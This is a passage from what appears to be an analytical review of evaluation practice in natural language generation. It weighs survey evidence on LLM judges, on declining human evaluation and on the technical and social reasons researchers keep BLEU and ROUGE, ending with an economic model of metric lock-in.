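Their large share of translation papers lowers the percentage, because translation researchers were slow to adopt judges, but it doesn't explain why the search found fewer judges than Yang and colleagues did. From 2023 onwards, their nine venues included all four of Yang and colleagues' conferences, so a complete search should have found more.

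The task filter doesn't explain the difference either. Before Yang and colleagues narrowed the sample to NLG and dropped the 15 tasks, their models had found LLM judges in 14.0% of all 14,171 papers, or about 1,980. Even if 16% of those were mistakes, as in the hand-checked sample, more than 1,600 would remain. Schmidtová and colleagues found 352 over the three years.

That leaves detection as the main cause. A pattern that needs a model's name followed by a verb would miss "a judge model scored the outputs", which names no model. It would probably also miss "we scored the outputs with GPT-4", where the verb comes first. The 82.4% recall doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a small set of papers and isn't a separate figure for LLM judges.

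The papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand suggest the same thing. All 284 had a human evaluation, and half also used an LLM judge. The full set has 1,445 papers from 2024 and 2025 counted as having a human evaluation, and about 80% of them would actually have one if the rate in the hand-read sample holds. If half of those also used an LLM judge, roughly 580 papers used both. Schmidtová and colleagues' figures imply only about 216, even with 2023 included.

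The true share of NLG papers that use an LLM judge is therefore probably much closer to Yang and colleagues' figure. That figure may be somewhat high, since they note that their models sometimes misclassified a learned metric as an LLM judge. If the precision of 0.84 also held for the 2025 papers, the share would be about 39% instead of 46%.

### Whether human evaluation is declining

Yang and colleagues and Schmidtová and colleagues disagree less about human evaluation than they appear to. Yang and colleagues report a fall of eight points, and the range that Schmidtová and colleagues call "stable", 34–42%, is also eight points wide. In January, Yang and colleagues used the same set of papers and described human evaluation as relatively stable except in question answering.

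The share of papers with a human evaluation also fell unevenly, with the clear drop in 2025. Over the six years, 1,711 of the 3,334 papers (51.3%) had one. That is about the same as the 2020 figure, so some of the years in between must have been higher. Schmidtová and colleagues found no trend over 2015–2025 (p = 0.69), but one low year at the end of eleven would hardly affect such a test.

Most of the difference between the two surveys' overall figures comes from the share of translation papers in each sample. For translation alone, they roughly agree. Yang and colleagues found human evaluation in 26% of translation papers, and Schmidtová and colleagues found it in about 30% in recent years. *Pearmut* (2026) reports a hand count of 26 out of 108 translation papers from 2025 (24%), or 32% after excluding papers that didn't need human evaluation. Since the overall figure in Yang and colleagues'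 sample is 51%, about 60% of their papers on other tasks must have included human evaluation. If translation made up half of their sample instead of a quarter, the overall figure would be about 43%, close to the top of Schmidtová and colleagues' range.

A large and fairly steady block of translation papers would also hide a fall in human evaluation for other tasks. The search terms might hide it too, because words such as "annotators" and "crowdsourcing" also appear in papers whose authors paid people to create a dataset. Those papers could be counted as using human evaluation even if nobody judged the system's output.

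The choice of denominator matters too. These are Mei and colleagues' counts from five conferences:

| Year | Papers on generating longer texts | Of these, with human evaluation | Share of these papers | Share of all conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

Human evaluation fell sharply as a share of papers on longer texts but rose slightly as a share of all papers. The number of human evaluations grew by half in 2025, while the number of papers on longer texts more than doubled. Language models sorted the papers, and people who read the selected ones found that about 20% didn't qualify, but errors of that size wouldn't produce a change this large.

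The kind of paper that counts as NLG has probably changed as well. Yang and colleagues' models classed 38% of ACL papers as NLG in 2020 and 76% of EMNLP papers in 2025. Researchers now use language models for almost everything, so many papers involve generated text but are not mainly about how well a system writes. Researchers have less reason to ask people to rate the writing in such work. Part of the decline in human evaluation may therefore come from these new kinds of papers, and researchers who study writing quality may still use it about as often as before.

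It is tempting to blame LLM judges for the rest. Yang and colleagues tested this with a regression that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a paper has a human evaluation, with the other factors held constant. The factors were the year, the task, the conference and whether the paper used an LLM judge. The results are ratios, so 1 means no effect:

| Factor | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
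|---|---|---|
| Uses an LLM judge | 1.28 | 1.16–1.41 |
| Published in 2025 (compared with 2020) | 0.86 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Translation | 0.49 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Question answering | 0.51 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Summarisation | 1.15 | 1.02–1.30 |
| Dialogue | 1.16 | 1.02–1.31 |

Papers with an LLM judge were 28% more likely to include a human evaluation than similar papers without a judge. In the raw counts, 64% of papers with a judge included a human evaluation, compared with 48% of the others. The ratio for 2025 is below 1 even after adjusting for the four main tasks, so a shift between those tasks doesn't fully explain that year's fall. But its interval reaches 1.00, so the evidence for a real decline is fairly weak.

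Yang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not replacing human evaluation. The regression shows that authors who use a judge don't usually skip human evaluation, but it can't show what the same authors would have done if LLM judges didn't exist. Researchers working on open-ended writing may need more evaluation of every kind, which would produce a ratio above 1 even if judges had displaced some human work.

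The regression also records only whether a paper had a human evaluation, not how large it was. A team that once paid people to rate 500 outputs might now have a judge rate all 500 and pay people to check 50. The paper would still count as having a human evaluation.

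## Methodological reasons for keeping an old metric

Authors rarely explain why they report BLEU or ROUGE, but other researchers have suggested reasons that could justify the choice. An old metric lets authors compare new results with earlier ones. It is inexpensive to run, gives the same score every time and works with existing datasets. Researchers also feel they know what its scores mean, and they have long tested it against human judgment. If these arguments hold, some apparent metric inertia is a sensible decision. But most hold only in part, and they are better reasons for reporting BLEU as an extra figure than for relying on it.

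### Comparison with earlier results

If a 2019 paper reports a BLEU score of 28 on a public test set, the author of a new system can compute BLEU on the same test set and see which score is higher. The 2019 paper has no COMET score, so an author who reports only COMET gives up this comparison.

BLEU scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers computed BLEU in the same way. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed that researchers compute BLEU with many different settings. One setting that varies is the number of reference translations. An English–Finnish system from WMT's 2017 contest scored 22.04 with one and 25.25 with two.

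A more common problem is that authors prepare the text differently before counting n-grams. They may keep "rich-text" whole or split it, separate punctuation from words or leave it attached, and keep or ignore capital letters. Each choice affects how many n-grams can match. When Post prepared the same translations in several ordinary ways, the highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on average, and by 1.8 points for German–English. Ignoring capital letters added more than a point to the German–English scores.

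Marie and colleagues ran a similar test on a Japanese–English system from WMT's 2020 contest. The translations stayed the same, and only the preparation of the output and the reference changed:

| Preparation of the text | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the scoring program's own | 25.5 | 0.536 |
| Capital letters removed | 26.9 | 0.549 |
| Words and punctuation separated first | 26.7 | 0.541 |
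| Text split more aggressively, punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 0.541 |

When the word splitting changed, the system appeared to gain 2.3 BLEU points, although none of its translations had improved. The same change affected chrF less. In the contest, the leading system on BLEU was only 1.1 points ahead of this system, and human judges preferred this one.

Readers could allow for these differences if papers described their settings, but many don't. Post checked seven influential translation papers and could not determine the settings for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Even the test set can be ambiguous. The English–German set from WMT 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers don't specify which they used.

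In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their scores. Many also used ROUGE programs with errors that produced incorrect scores, and readers can seldom tell which program a paper used. These errors are a worse problem than differences in BLEU settings, since BLEU scores computed with different settings may all be correct.

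Comparing scores across papers is no more reliable with learned metrics than with BLEU. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports scores for the same system under two versions of the COMET software. The newer version raised the English–German score from 0.796 to 0.837 but lowered the English–Chinese score from 0.911 to 0.862, so no fixed correction would work. Of 417 papers checked, 50 (12%) didn't name the COMET model they had used. BLEU's advantage for such comparisons is therefore that more old scores are available.

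### Whether a standard kept BLEU in place

Post released SacreBLEU to standardise BLEU. The program downloads the test set, so the user never handles the reference, and it applies the same text preparation as WMT. It also prints a signature, a short line of text that records the settings: whether capital letters counted, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set, the rules for splitting text into words and the program's version. Two scores with the same signature are comparable.

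SacreBLEU followed the example of parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence grammar. Parsing researchers had settled on one scoring program, evalb, which fixed details such as whether punctuation counts, and this had let them compare scores safely for almost thirty years. Their experience supports having a standard, but it also shows how long one can last. By making BLEU more reliable, SacreBLEU may have removed one of the better reasons to abandon it. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a faster way to compute BLEU, still calls SacreBLEU the "gold standard" for published scores.

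SacreBLEU probably had little effect on BLEU's popularity. Nearly every translation paper used BLEU well before SacreBLEU came out in 2018, and BLEU's share fell in the 2020s even though SacreBLEU was available. SacreBLEU can also compute chrF, a somewhat better metric, but few of its users switched to it, which only required changing one option.

SacreBLEU didn't fully solve the problem of incomparable scores either. Marie and colleagues, who call the tool "a patch" for questionable practices, found papers that compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs or left out the signature. Even matching signatures show only that two authors scored their translations in the same way. Marie and colleagues' English–German system scored 26.6 when they trained it without sentence pairs longer than 60 word pieces, and 30.9 when they raised the limit to 120. Papers seldom mention this kind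 of filtering, so a reader could easily credit a new method with a gain that came from the data.

Comparison with an older system is still a fair reason to include a BLEU score, but not to rely on it. If the older system's translations are available, researchers can score them with any metric.

### Cost and speed

BLEU needs only a laptop and a few seconds, so no alternative will beat it on cost. What matters is whether the alternatives cost enough to be a real obstacle. Gowda, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *PyMarian*, timed learned metrics on 364,200 translations, which were all the entries in WMT's 2023 translation contest. They used one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2017, and compared the metrics' original software with their own faster version:

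| Metric | Original software | Faster software |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 39 minutes | 8 minutes |
| COMET-22 | 63 minutes | 11 minutes |
| COMETKiwi-XL, a large COMET model that needs no reference | 4 hours 48 minutes | 32 minutes |

A typical paper involves far fewer translations. At the slower of these speeds, COMET-22 would score a test set of 2,000 sentences in about 20 seconds, after taking about 40 seconds to load. Scoring takes longer without a GPU. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports one job that took 113 seconds on a GPU and 2,262 seconds, 20 times as long, on an ordinary processor. Such a wait is inconvenient, but it is a weak reason to leave COMET out of a paper that took months to write.

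Smaller networks can reduce the computation further. *EffEval* (2022) found that metrics built on a compact network called TinyBERT kept 97% of their quality on average and ran more than five times as fast. However, Gowda and colleagues couldn't load the largest COMETKiwi model on their GPUs, although each had 32 gigabytes of memory.

Speed is a much better reason to keep an old metric while a system is still in training. A developer may want to score every sentence in every batch, perhaps millions in all, and a slow metric would delay training. *TensorBLEU* computes BLEU for many sentences at once on the GPU for this purpose. But the need for fast scoring during training has no bearing on which metric should support the final claim.

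An LLM judge usually costs more than an old metric, because the provider charges for every text. At a tenth of a cent per judgment, scoring 2,000 outputs from each of five systems would cost $10, and repeating each judgment three times would bring that to $30. Many laboratories can afford this for a final evaluation, but not for every small change to a system. Researchers can avoid the provider's charge by running a judge on their own computers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a test of two such judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are free to download. However, small models like these can be much less accurate than the best commercial ones.

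### Repeatability

Repeatability is a stronger reason to keep BLEU, which always gives the same score for the same text, reference and settings. An LLM judge's scores may vary between runs, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between them even when the prompt and settings stayed the same. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but multiplies the cost.

A commercial model used as a judge can also be withdrawn. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model stops accepting requests through the standard service after its shutdown date. A user commenting on OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* pointed out that two preview versions of GPT-4 had already been shut down on 26 March 2026. Researchers can no longer use that service to score a new system with either version and compare the result with a score from an older paper.

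This can happen even within a single study. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models were to score essays in Portuguese and English. The provider restricted access to one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A less obvious problem is that a provider can attach an existing model name to a different model, so the researchers had every judge score the same 12 essays at intervals to detect changes in its behaviour.

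Replacing a judge model that is no longer available with a newer one changes the measurement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up gave a robust improvement, but further increases in size did not, nor did moving from one MiniMax release to the next.

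Researchers can't always convert an old LLM judge's scores into a new one's. If the old judge scored text A above text B and the new judge reverses them, no formula that only stretches or shifts the scale can restore the original order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore recommends scoring a fixed set of texts with both judges first. If all the scores moved up or down together, researchers can correct for the shift. If the ranks changed, they need to score the old outputs again. If the new judge can't tell the texts apart, they shouldn't use its scores.

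All this is a real drawback of commercial judges, and it is awkward for translation, where they are currently the most accurate automatic metrics. But BLEU isn't the only alternative. COMET gives essentially the same score each time if the model and software stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* fixed the exact versions of its open models, and anyone who keeps a copy of such a model can go on using it. Some variation may remain, since *JudgeArena* (2026) lists GPU arithmetic among the sources of randomness that researchers can't fully control.

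A repeatable metric can still be inaccurate. For example, scoring translations by counting their letters would be perfectly repeatable but wouldn't measure their quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* makes the same distinction for LLM judges by measuring their agreement with themselves separately from their agreement with people. A sensible compromise is to base the claim on the more accurate metric, publish the outputs, and add a BLEU or chrF score that others can reproduce years later.

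### Datasets with one reference

In their survey, Yang and colleagues attribute part of metric inertia to older datasets, which typically provide one reference for each input. Counting the words an output shares with a reference is quick and easy, so researchers default to BLEU or ROUGE. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by checking whether researchers use BLEU less often on other kinds of datasets.

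This explanation accounts for why researchers use a reference-based metric, but not for why they choose BLEU over BERTScore or BLEURT, which can use the same references. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend both as replacements for the overlap metrics. COMET also needs the source text, but translation datasets always include it.

Having a single reference should be a reason to avoid BLEU, because it penalises more legitimate alternatives when it has only one text to match. COMET accepts only one reference, so a single-reference dataset suits it better than it suits BLEU. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested three ways of combining COMET scores from two references, and none consistently improved COMET's agreement with human judgements.

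Replacing BLEU with BERTScore doesn't remove the dependence on a reference. If the reference is poor or incomplete, both metrics still compare the output with it. Reference-free metrics avoid this problem. COMETKiwi compares a translation directly with its source, and an LLM judge can compare a summary with its article.

Dropping the reference creates other problems. COMETKiwi has no information about which language the translation should be in, because only the reference would have supplied it. It also scored a blank line higher than a real system's translation for 8 of 550 German–English sentences.

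COMET can score failed outputs too highly, even with a reference. When a system produced Ukrainian instead of Russian, its COMET score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* therefore recommends BLEU or chrF as a check for blank outputs and wrong languages. This is a good but narrow reason to keep an overlap metric. The check also requires sentence-level scores, because one blank line barely changes the overall score. When Marie and colleagues deleted one sentence from a system's output, its BLEU score stayed at 25.5.

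### What one BLEU point is worth

Many translation researchers have seen thousands of BLEU scores and feel they know what a gain of one point means, but a gain of 0.4 in COMET may mean nothing to them. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, accept that some people may keep BLEU for this reason, "if only to ground their understanding". They tried to make gains in other metrics as easy to interpret, and also tested whether researchers' intuitions about BLEU are right.

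They used a private Microsoft collection of human ratings covering 6,530 pairs of translation systems and 94 languages. For each metric, they sorted the pairs by the difference between the two systems' scores. Then, for a given difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often people preferred the system with the higher score. Finally, they fitted a smooth curve to the results:

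estimated agreement = a ÷ (1 + e^(−b × difference))

Here a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, however large the difference, and b controls how quickly it gets there. Kocmi and colleagues estimated both numbers separately for each metric. The table shows the difference needed for each level of agreement with people, with all three metrics on a 100-point scale:

| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
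|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

When one system leads another by half a BLEU point, people prefer it only slightly more often than chance. With a one-point lead, they prefer it about two times in three. Researchers can also interpret an unfamiliar metric by converting its score differences into BLEU points. For example, a gain of 0.56 in COMET is about as trustworthy as a gain of 2.34 BLEU points. Kocmi and colleagues released a tool that does this conversion, so it is hard to defend BLEU on the grounds that only its scores are interpretable.

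These are averages, however, and what a BLEU point means depends heavily on the systems being compared. A two-point lead matches human judgment about 90% of the time when one system is an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams built them. A developer's intuitions about BLEU, formed over years of adjusting one system, may therefore be good for that system but badly misleading when applied to a rival's. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

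A single bad output can also produce a large difference in score. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times and left the other translations unchanged, BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop that would normally suggest a much worse system. BLEU pools its counts across the test set, so thousands of wrong words in one sentence lowered the precision of the whole set.

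The conversion table will need updating as systems change, since almost none of the systems behind it were large language models. On the scale used here, Lavie and colleagues' 80% thresholds from WMT25 were 3.0 for BLEU and 1.7 for COMET. Their test was stricter because it required a significant human preference, so both thresholds should be higher than in the table. But BLEU's rose by about a quarter while COMET's tripled, which suggests that a COMET point has lost much more of its value than a BLEU point. This fits the evidence that some developers now tune their systems for COMET. Researchers who learned in 2024 what a COMET point was worth would already need to learn it again, so BLEU's relative stability is a modest argument for keeping it.

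### The body of evidence

Researchers might also keep BLEU because they know so much about it. When Reiter reviewed its record in 2018, few newer metrics had a comparable one. A cautious researcher could reasonably prefer a metric with known faults to one with unknown faults.

In 2020, Reiter pointed out that this reasoning can become circular, since researchers who avoid a new metric for lack of evidence don't produce that evidence. But he doubted that evidence was the real reason for BLEU's position. Many researchers used BLEU where the evidence was against it, such as in German–English translation and in generating text other than translations. ROUGE also dominated summarisation, although the evidence for it was much weaker than for BLEU.

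His second point is stronger. If ROUGE became as dominant as BLEU without strong evidence, then a metric doesn't need such evidence to become dominant. The misuse of BLEU outside translation reveals little about the researchers who use it carefully within translation, because those who misuse it may be different people.

Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, quotes a count by Gehrmann and colleagues in which every paper that introduced a summarisation model at the main language-processing conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. He also describes a study of computer-written notes on medical consultations, which doctors corrected before filing. Simple edit distance predicted the time the corrections took better than all seven versions of ROUGE tested. Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.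 Its correlation with editing time was 0.55, below the 0.7 that Reiter considers the minimum for a useful metric. This is one study of one kind of summary, but a metric chosen for its record should do better than such a basic measure.

New metrics can stay untested because few researchers use them, which gives others little reason to adopt them. This circular problem has largely gone in translation, where by 2024 researchers could no longer say that the main learned metrics were untested. The organisers of WMT's metrics contest test new metrics against human ratings every year, whether or not anyone else uses them. Using Microsoft data on 6,530 pairs of systems, Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with people about which system was better in 70% of pairs, and COMET-22 in 79%.

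BLEU's long record is also partly out of date. BLEU agreed with people on 74% of the system pairs from 2019 to 2021, but on only 61% of those from 2022 and 2023. COMET-22's agreement also fell, from 82% to 71%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality and harder to separate, and they note that the later data covered more kinds of text and used a different rating method. Whatever the cause, a correlation from 2010 is weak evidence of how well BLEU ranks systems in 2026.

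The circular problem remains for tasks such as story generation, which have no regular contest with human ratings. It also takes a new form with LLM judges. BLEU has had the same formula since 2002, so evidence about it accumulates. A provider, however, may withdraw an LLM judge within two or three years, and tests of one version don't automatically apply to the next. Researchers who want to build up evidence about a judge have good reason to choose an open model and keep using the same version, provided they check periodically that newer ones aren't much better.

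## Social reasons for keeping an old metric

The technical arguments for BLEU and ROUGE mostly support reporting them as extra figures. They don't explain why so many researchers based their conclusions on them. One social explanation is that researchers use the metrics that colleagues, reviewers and funders expect. A little of the evidence for this comes from researchers' and reviewers' own words. Other social explanations are based on counts of published papers.

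### Metrics as a way of keeping score

In 2020, Reiter suggested that researchers in language processing wanted a simple "scoring function" that let them publish papers about doing 1% better on a dataset, and that they were not very interested in how useful their systems would be. He compared this function to the scoring in a computer game, which players accept without question while they try to beat each other.

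If he is right, criticizing BLEU for agreeing poorly with human judges has little effect because researchers use it the way tennis players use their scoring system. It has to be the same for everyone, but it doesn't have to predict anything.

Reiter predicted from this that whatever metric people choose for the first contests on a new task will persist, and that established researchers will resist a change because they have spent years getting to know the old metric. On this view, BLEU became the standard metric in translation because it was the first plausible one. Reiter suspected there was "a lot of truth" to this explanation, but he had no data on motives.

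### How the predictions have held up

BLEU's spread to new tasks is roughly what we would expect from Reiter's argument. Leaderboards are the part of research most like a game with a score, and *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found BLEU used for question answering, summarisation and text generation as well as translation. Researchers who mainly wanted to predict usefulness would have tested BLEU on each task before using it. But BLEU is still the leading metric in dialogue, even though Reiter's 2018 review did not support that use.

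Sai and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the early years, though, which is that researchers had few other metrics. The years since 2015 are a better test of the social explanations, and the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that use of FactCC rose in 2021 and 2022 but has since declined, even though it was one of the first trained metrics for checking a summary's facts.

The behaviour of NLG specialists is also hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers only want a way of keeping score. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that by 2010 the wider field expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers, while the NLG community insisted on human evaluation. The specialists knew about BLEU, but they could point to studies suggesting that such metrics were unreliable for their work, and this evidence seems to have influenced them.

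Some of that difference has lasted. Schmidtová and colleagues found human evaluation in 53.1% of papers at specialist venues such as INLG and 36.0% at the main general ones, over all years. However, this may be because specialist venues publish fewer translation papers, which rarely include human evaluation. When Yang and colleagues held the task and year constant for 2020–2025, the choice of conference made no significant difference.

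COMET's rise is the clearest evidence against a strong version of Reiter's argument. In 2020, the year COMET came out, Reiter was beginning to wonder whether it was "almost impossible" to get researchers to use a new metric for an established task. By 2021 COMET was the fourth most used metric in papers that dealt only with translation, and from 2022 it was second. A weaker version of the argument holds, since BLEU was still first in 2025.

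There is also little sign that established groups led the resistance. Google developed BLEURT and MetricX, and Kocmi and colleagues used Microsoft's private collection of human ratings to argue against comparing unrelated systems with BLEU. Large companies sell products and benefit from knowing which system is better, so they may be less attached to a familiar score than Reiter expected. Individual researchers may still have resisted, but the evidence is a handful of reviewers' comments.

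### What researchers say about their choices

The best direct evidence on motives is in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*. Its researchers interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations who develop or study NLG systems, then surveyed 61 people, about half of whom worked only in academia. One question asked respondents to rank the considerations that guided their evaluations. The table shows how many put each one in their top three:

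| Consideration | All | Academics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing standards and practices | 55% | 67% | 43% |
| Available datasets and metrics | 36% | 45% | 26% |
| Good performance in real use | 29% | 12% | 46% |

Academics ranked convention far above real use, while the others gave the two about equal weight. This fits Reiter's view of academic research, as does the finding that 39% of the academics had no plans to give their system to real users, compared with 13% of the others. One interviewee said they usually "try not to think about" users.

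Following convention can still be sensible. A researcher might do so to keep results comparable with earlier work, or because the research community has thought harder about evaluation than any one member has time to. The ranking shows that standards matter to researchers, but it does not show why.

In the same survey, 68% of academics said they often or always used metrics developed for other NLG tasks, but only 32% agreed that such metrics could be reliably reused or adapted. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of the academics regularly borrowed metrics without agreeing that this was reliable. The gap was smaller among the other respondents, of whom 47% regularly borrowed metrics and 53% considered this reliable.

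Those academics may only have wanted to keep score, or they may have had nothing better to use. In the same survey, 36% of respondents ranked a lack of relevant metrics among the top three resource constraints on their evaluations.

Many researchers also trust the old metrics. Half of the respondents agreed that standard automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, were a reliable way to assess their own system. These respondents are mistaken about the evidence, or perhaps right about a narrow use, and either would explain their use of BLEU without gamesmanship. But 85% of respondents often or always used automatic metrics, so many used them without agreeing that they were reliable.

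Most respondents (69%) thought that automatic metrics should often or always be judged by how well they correlate with human evaluations, but authors hardly ever give this as their reason for choosing a metric.

The survey also helps explain why old metrics stay in results tables after new ones arrive. More than half of respondents (54%) agreed that it is good practice to evaluate a system with as many automatic metrics as possible, which *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* calls the "kitchen sink" approach. One interviewee said "you kind of just throw it all at the wall" and described adding any new metric to the set already in use. Another ended up with many metrics because each had faults and none covered everything the others did.

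The second interviewee's reason is good, at least if the metrics have different faults. But if researchers add metrics and never remove any, the oldest ones stay. Using more metrics also makes it more likely that one will show a gain by chance. If a new system is no better than the old one, and each of ten independent metrics has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant gain, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but authors who can choose which gain to emphasise still have an advantage.

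Old metrics can also affect which systems reach human evaluation. Among respondents who used online crowdworkers to judge outputs, 47% said that a system often or always had to do well on automatic metrics first. This saves money, since there may be hundreds of versions to choose from. But if BLEU underrates a version that rewords freely, people never see its output and nobody discovers that the score was too low. Evidence against the metric then accumulates more slowly than it should.

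The survey is evidence that these motives exist, but its percentages are only a rough measure of how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and referrals, and most participants did research on English-language systems in richer countries. The survey also dates from 2022, before LLM judges became common.

### Reviewers and the pressure to publish

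Authors may keep an old metric because they expect reviewers to ask for it. In the 2022 survey, 90% of the academics gave reporting results in a paper as one purpose of evaluation, so reviewers' expectations should matter to them.

In a public collection of reviews from the 2017 ACL conference, Marie and colleagues found a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" because a paper gave METEOR scores and no BLEU scores. They add that reviewers may even ask authors to drop other metrics, a request they consider worse.

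The reviewer's suspicion may have been reasonable. Authors who leave out the metric that everyone else reports may have computed it and disliked the result, and asking for it is a simple check against selective reporting. But whatever the reviewer's motive, authors take a risk by leaving BLEU out, while including it takes almost no effort. The size of that risk is unknown, because Marie and colleagues quote one comment and don't count how often reviewers make such requests.

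There is no survey of comparable quality on whether reviewers made authors report BLEU. The nearest evidence concerns error analysis, in which researchers sort a system's mistakes into categories. *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of NLG researchers that received 72 responses, though many people skipped questions. Of the 31 who answered the question about the value of error analyses, 29 agreed that they are a valuable part of a paper. Yet the paper cites a count that found error analyses in only about 23% of papers from three 2021 conferences.

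When 32 people were asked what would make them more likely to do an error analysis, 24 agreed that more attention from reviewers would help, and only two disagreed. For more time, 26 agreed, and for more money, 24. Researchers seem to respond to what reviewers reward, even when they already value the work itself. However, people who care about error analysis were probably more likely to take part, and respondents can easily say they would do more of it under better conditions. Error analysis also takes far more work than running COMET, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for keeping an old metric than for skipping error analysis.

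In a 2025 blog post, Reiter recalled a senior researcher who agreed that metrics like BLEU didn't mean much but used them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants. The remark comes from one unnamed person and was reported by a critic of the practice.

In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter argues that "quick and dirty" evaluation results from many people feeling pressure to publish large numbers of papers, while reviewers often show limited interest in whether metrics are valid or experiments rigorous. In *I am worried by NLP research culture*, Reiter (2026) calls the culture worse than in 1990, because many researchers now aim for a certain number of conference papers to start a PhD, finish one or get promoted.

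Reiter has worked in the field since 1990 and his views are plausible, but neither piece measures the pressure or links it to the choice of metric. A better research culture did not mean better experiments either. Reiter himself counted 25 papers at the 1990 NLG conference, none of which included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis.

Reviewers can ask for BLEU without being interested in whether it is valid. A reviewer in a hurry may just check that the usual scores are there. An author who replaces BLEU with a more accurate metric then gains little and risks a complaint.

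Publication pressure alone does not explain metric inertia well, because it favours any quick and accepted method, old or new. An author in a hurry can run COMET in minutes, or have an LLM judge score a test set in an afternoon. Pressure explains much better why authors skip human evaluation. Reiter's own account supports this view. In 2025 he thought that evaluation methods had improved a great deal since 2020 while attitudes had hardly changed, which would mean that better metrics can spread without better attitudes.

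### Lock-in

Researchers could keep an inferior metric even if they all cared about accuracy, because each one's best choice depends on what the others use. Economists call this lock-in. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even though the rival Dvorak layout was faster.

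W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains the mechanism with a model in which people choose between two technologies one at a time, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose half the people prefer A by three points, half prefer B by three points, and each earlier adopter adds one point. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But once the order in which people choose happens to put one technology four adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other do better with the leader, so everyone after that picks the leader.

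BLEU had no serious rival when it was introduced. By the time researchers had alternatives, they had years of BLEU scores to compare with, and readers and reviewers knew how to interpret them.

Other economists dispute that lock-in often leaves people with an inferior standard. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Some of it came from tests in which Dvorak himself was apparently involved, and a 1956 government study found no benefit in retraining typists. They also argued that if a better standard is worth much more than the cost of switching, someone can usually profit by organising the switch, for example by giving the new product away.

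Both objections apply to metrics. COMET was clearly better than BLEU in 2022 but not in 2025, so researchers who stayed with BLEU weren't always using a worse metric. The argument about profit is weaker here, because COMET was already free and its developers had no obvious way to pay thousands of researchers to change their habits. Conference organisers could coordinate a switch but wouldn't profit from it.

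Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that if everyone has the same preferences and knows it, they will all move to a better standard, because the first to move can count on the others to follow. People get stuck when they are unsure what the others want, like a researcher who privately distrusts BLEU but assumes that reviewers trust it. The 2022 survey suggests that doubts about BLEU are common, so publicising them might make switching easier.

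### An illustration with numbers

A paper, unlike a typist, can use two standards at once, and a simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a metric's value to an author is its quality plus 4 times the share of papers that use it, because a widely used metric allows more comparisons. The old metric has a quality of 1 and the new one has a quality of 2.

First suppose that each paper can report only one metric, and that x is the share of papers that have switched:

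value of the old metric = 1 + 4(1 − x)

value of the new metric = 2 + 4x

| Share that has switched | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 37.5% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 6 |

If all papers switched, everyone would get 6 instead of 5. But the first author to switch drops from 5 to 2, and switching benefits an author only after more than 37.5% of papers have switched, so nobody starts without some coordination.

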